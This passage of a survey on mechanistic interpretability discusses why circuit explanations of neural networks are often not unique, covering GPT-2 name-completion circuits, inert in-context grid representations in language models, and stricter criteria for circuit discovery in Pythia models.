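They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a group causally, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 different placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on the network is therefore not always enough to identify one algorithm.

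As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger but also do many more things, so these results don't show whether explanations of them are more or less ambiguous.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their program searches for a small, accurate circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing connections. For this task, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the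 wrong one every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections. That is 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair, and about twice what two random selections of the same sizes would share on average. On the other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

Across 20 such circuits for the name task, only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a single privileged mechanism. But a circuit with only those 11 connections chose the right name more than 90% of the time, so the 20 circuits share much more of their function than the count suggests. Three of the 11 reached 86.7% on their own. Cutting any one of these three from the complete model made almost no difference, but cutting any two reduced the model's accuracy to about 31%.

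### Information that a model does not use

Another risk is finding a clear representation that has little to do with the answer. For example, besides its three main circles, the pizza network has three partner circles on which nearly opposite numbers become neighbours. These partner circles are easy to see in the positions the network gives the numbers, but Zhong and colleagues report that they have little influence on its answers. The partner circles alone give the right sum only 16.7% of the time.

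*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* looks for such "inert" representations in four open-weights language models. The researchers placed unrelated words on a grid and gave each model a long list of the words visited on a random walk across it. As the list grew, the model's activations for words that were neighbours on the grid became more alike, until the activations reflected the grid's layout.

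The models could continue the walk when it appeared in their own reply. When it appeared in the user's message, which put a few formatting markers between the walk and the answer, they often failed. Their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a second task, a few examples paired words by a rule, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the same rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

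A model may have lacked a usable map rather than ignored one. The words in the examples reflected the grid less clearly than the same words in the walk, so the map may not have been available where the model needed it. The researchers also measured the map by averaging each word's activations over 50 steps, which may show a clearer grid than the model has at any one position. They inferred that the map was inert mainly from wrong answers. Editing the map and checking whether the answers changed would be a more direct test.

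### What stricter criteria can rule out

Two circuits can also have different connections and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The prompt contains "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and the model has to answer "D". Some circuits came from prompts with rare words and others from prompts with common ones.

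Most of the variation between the circuits came from the search, although they looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same group of words shared 38.5% of their connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different groups. Connections found for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. Swapping activations between groups also showed that the groups' internal representations were interchangeable.

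The researchers checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests separated these two mechanisms, but the researchers did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

When evaluating a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

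Circuits also overlap more when the search has a stricter goal. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the lowest overlap was 6% for circuits chosen only for favoring the right name, and 34% for circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit therefore came from the looser goal.

But matching the model's output is not a sufficient test of a circuit either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that scores based on this match can rank one circuit above another of the same size that performs better on new examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may process examples of one task in different ways, which a standard search would merge into a single circuit. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them before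 searching.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that a circuit meets a chosen standard of accuracy and would no longer meet it if any one component were removed. However, another circuit with different components could have the same guarantee.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also question whether explanations have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough for many purposes.

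Lee and colleagues argue that when two interpretations fit the same data, we should choose between them by testing their predictions under unfamiliar conditions. In modular addition, this requires changing the network, because there are no new inputs to test. The pizza account's formula predicts the differences between the two numbers being added at which a network with one circle should fail.
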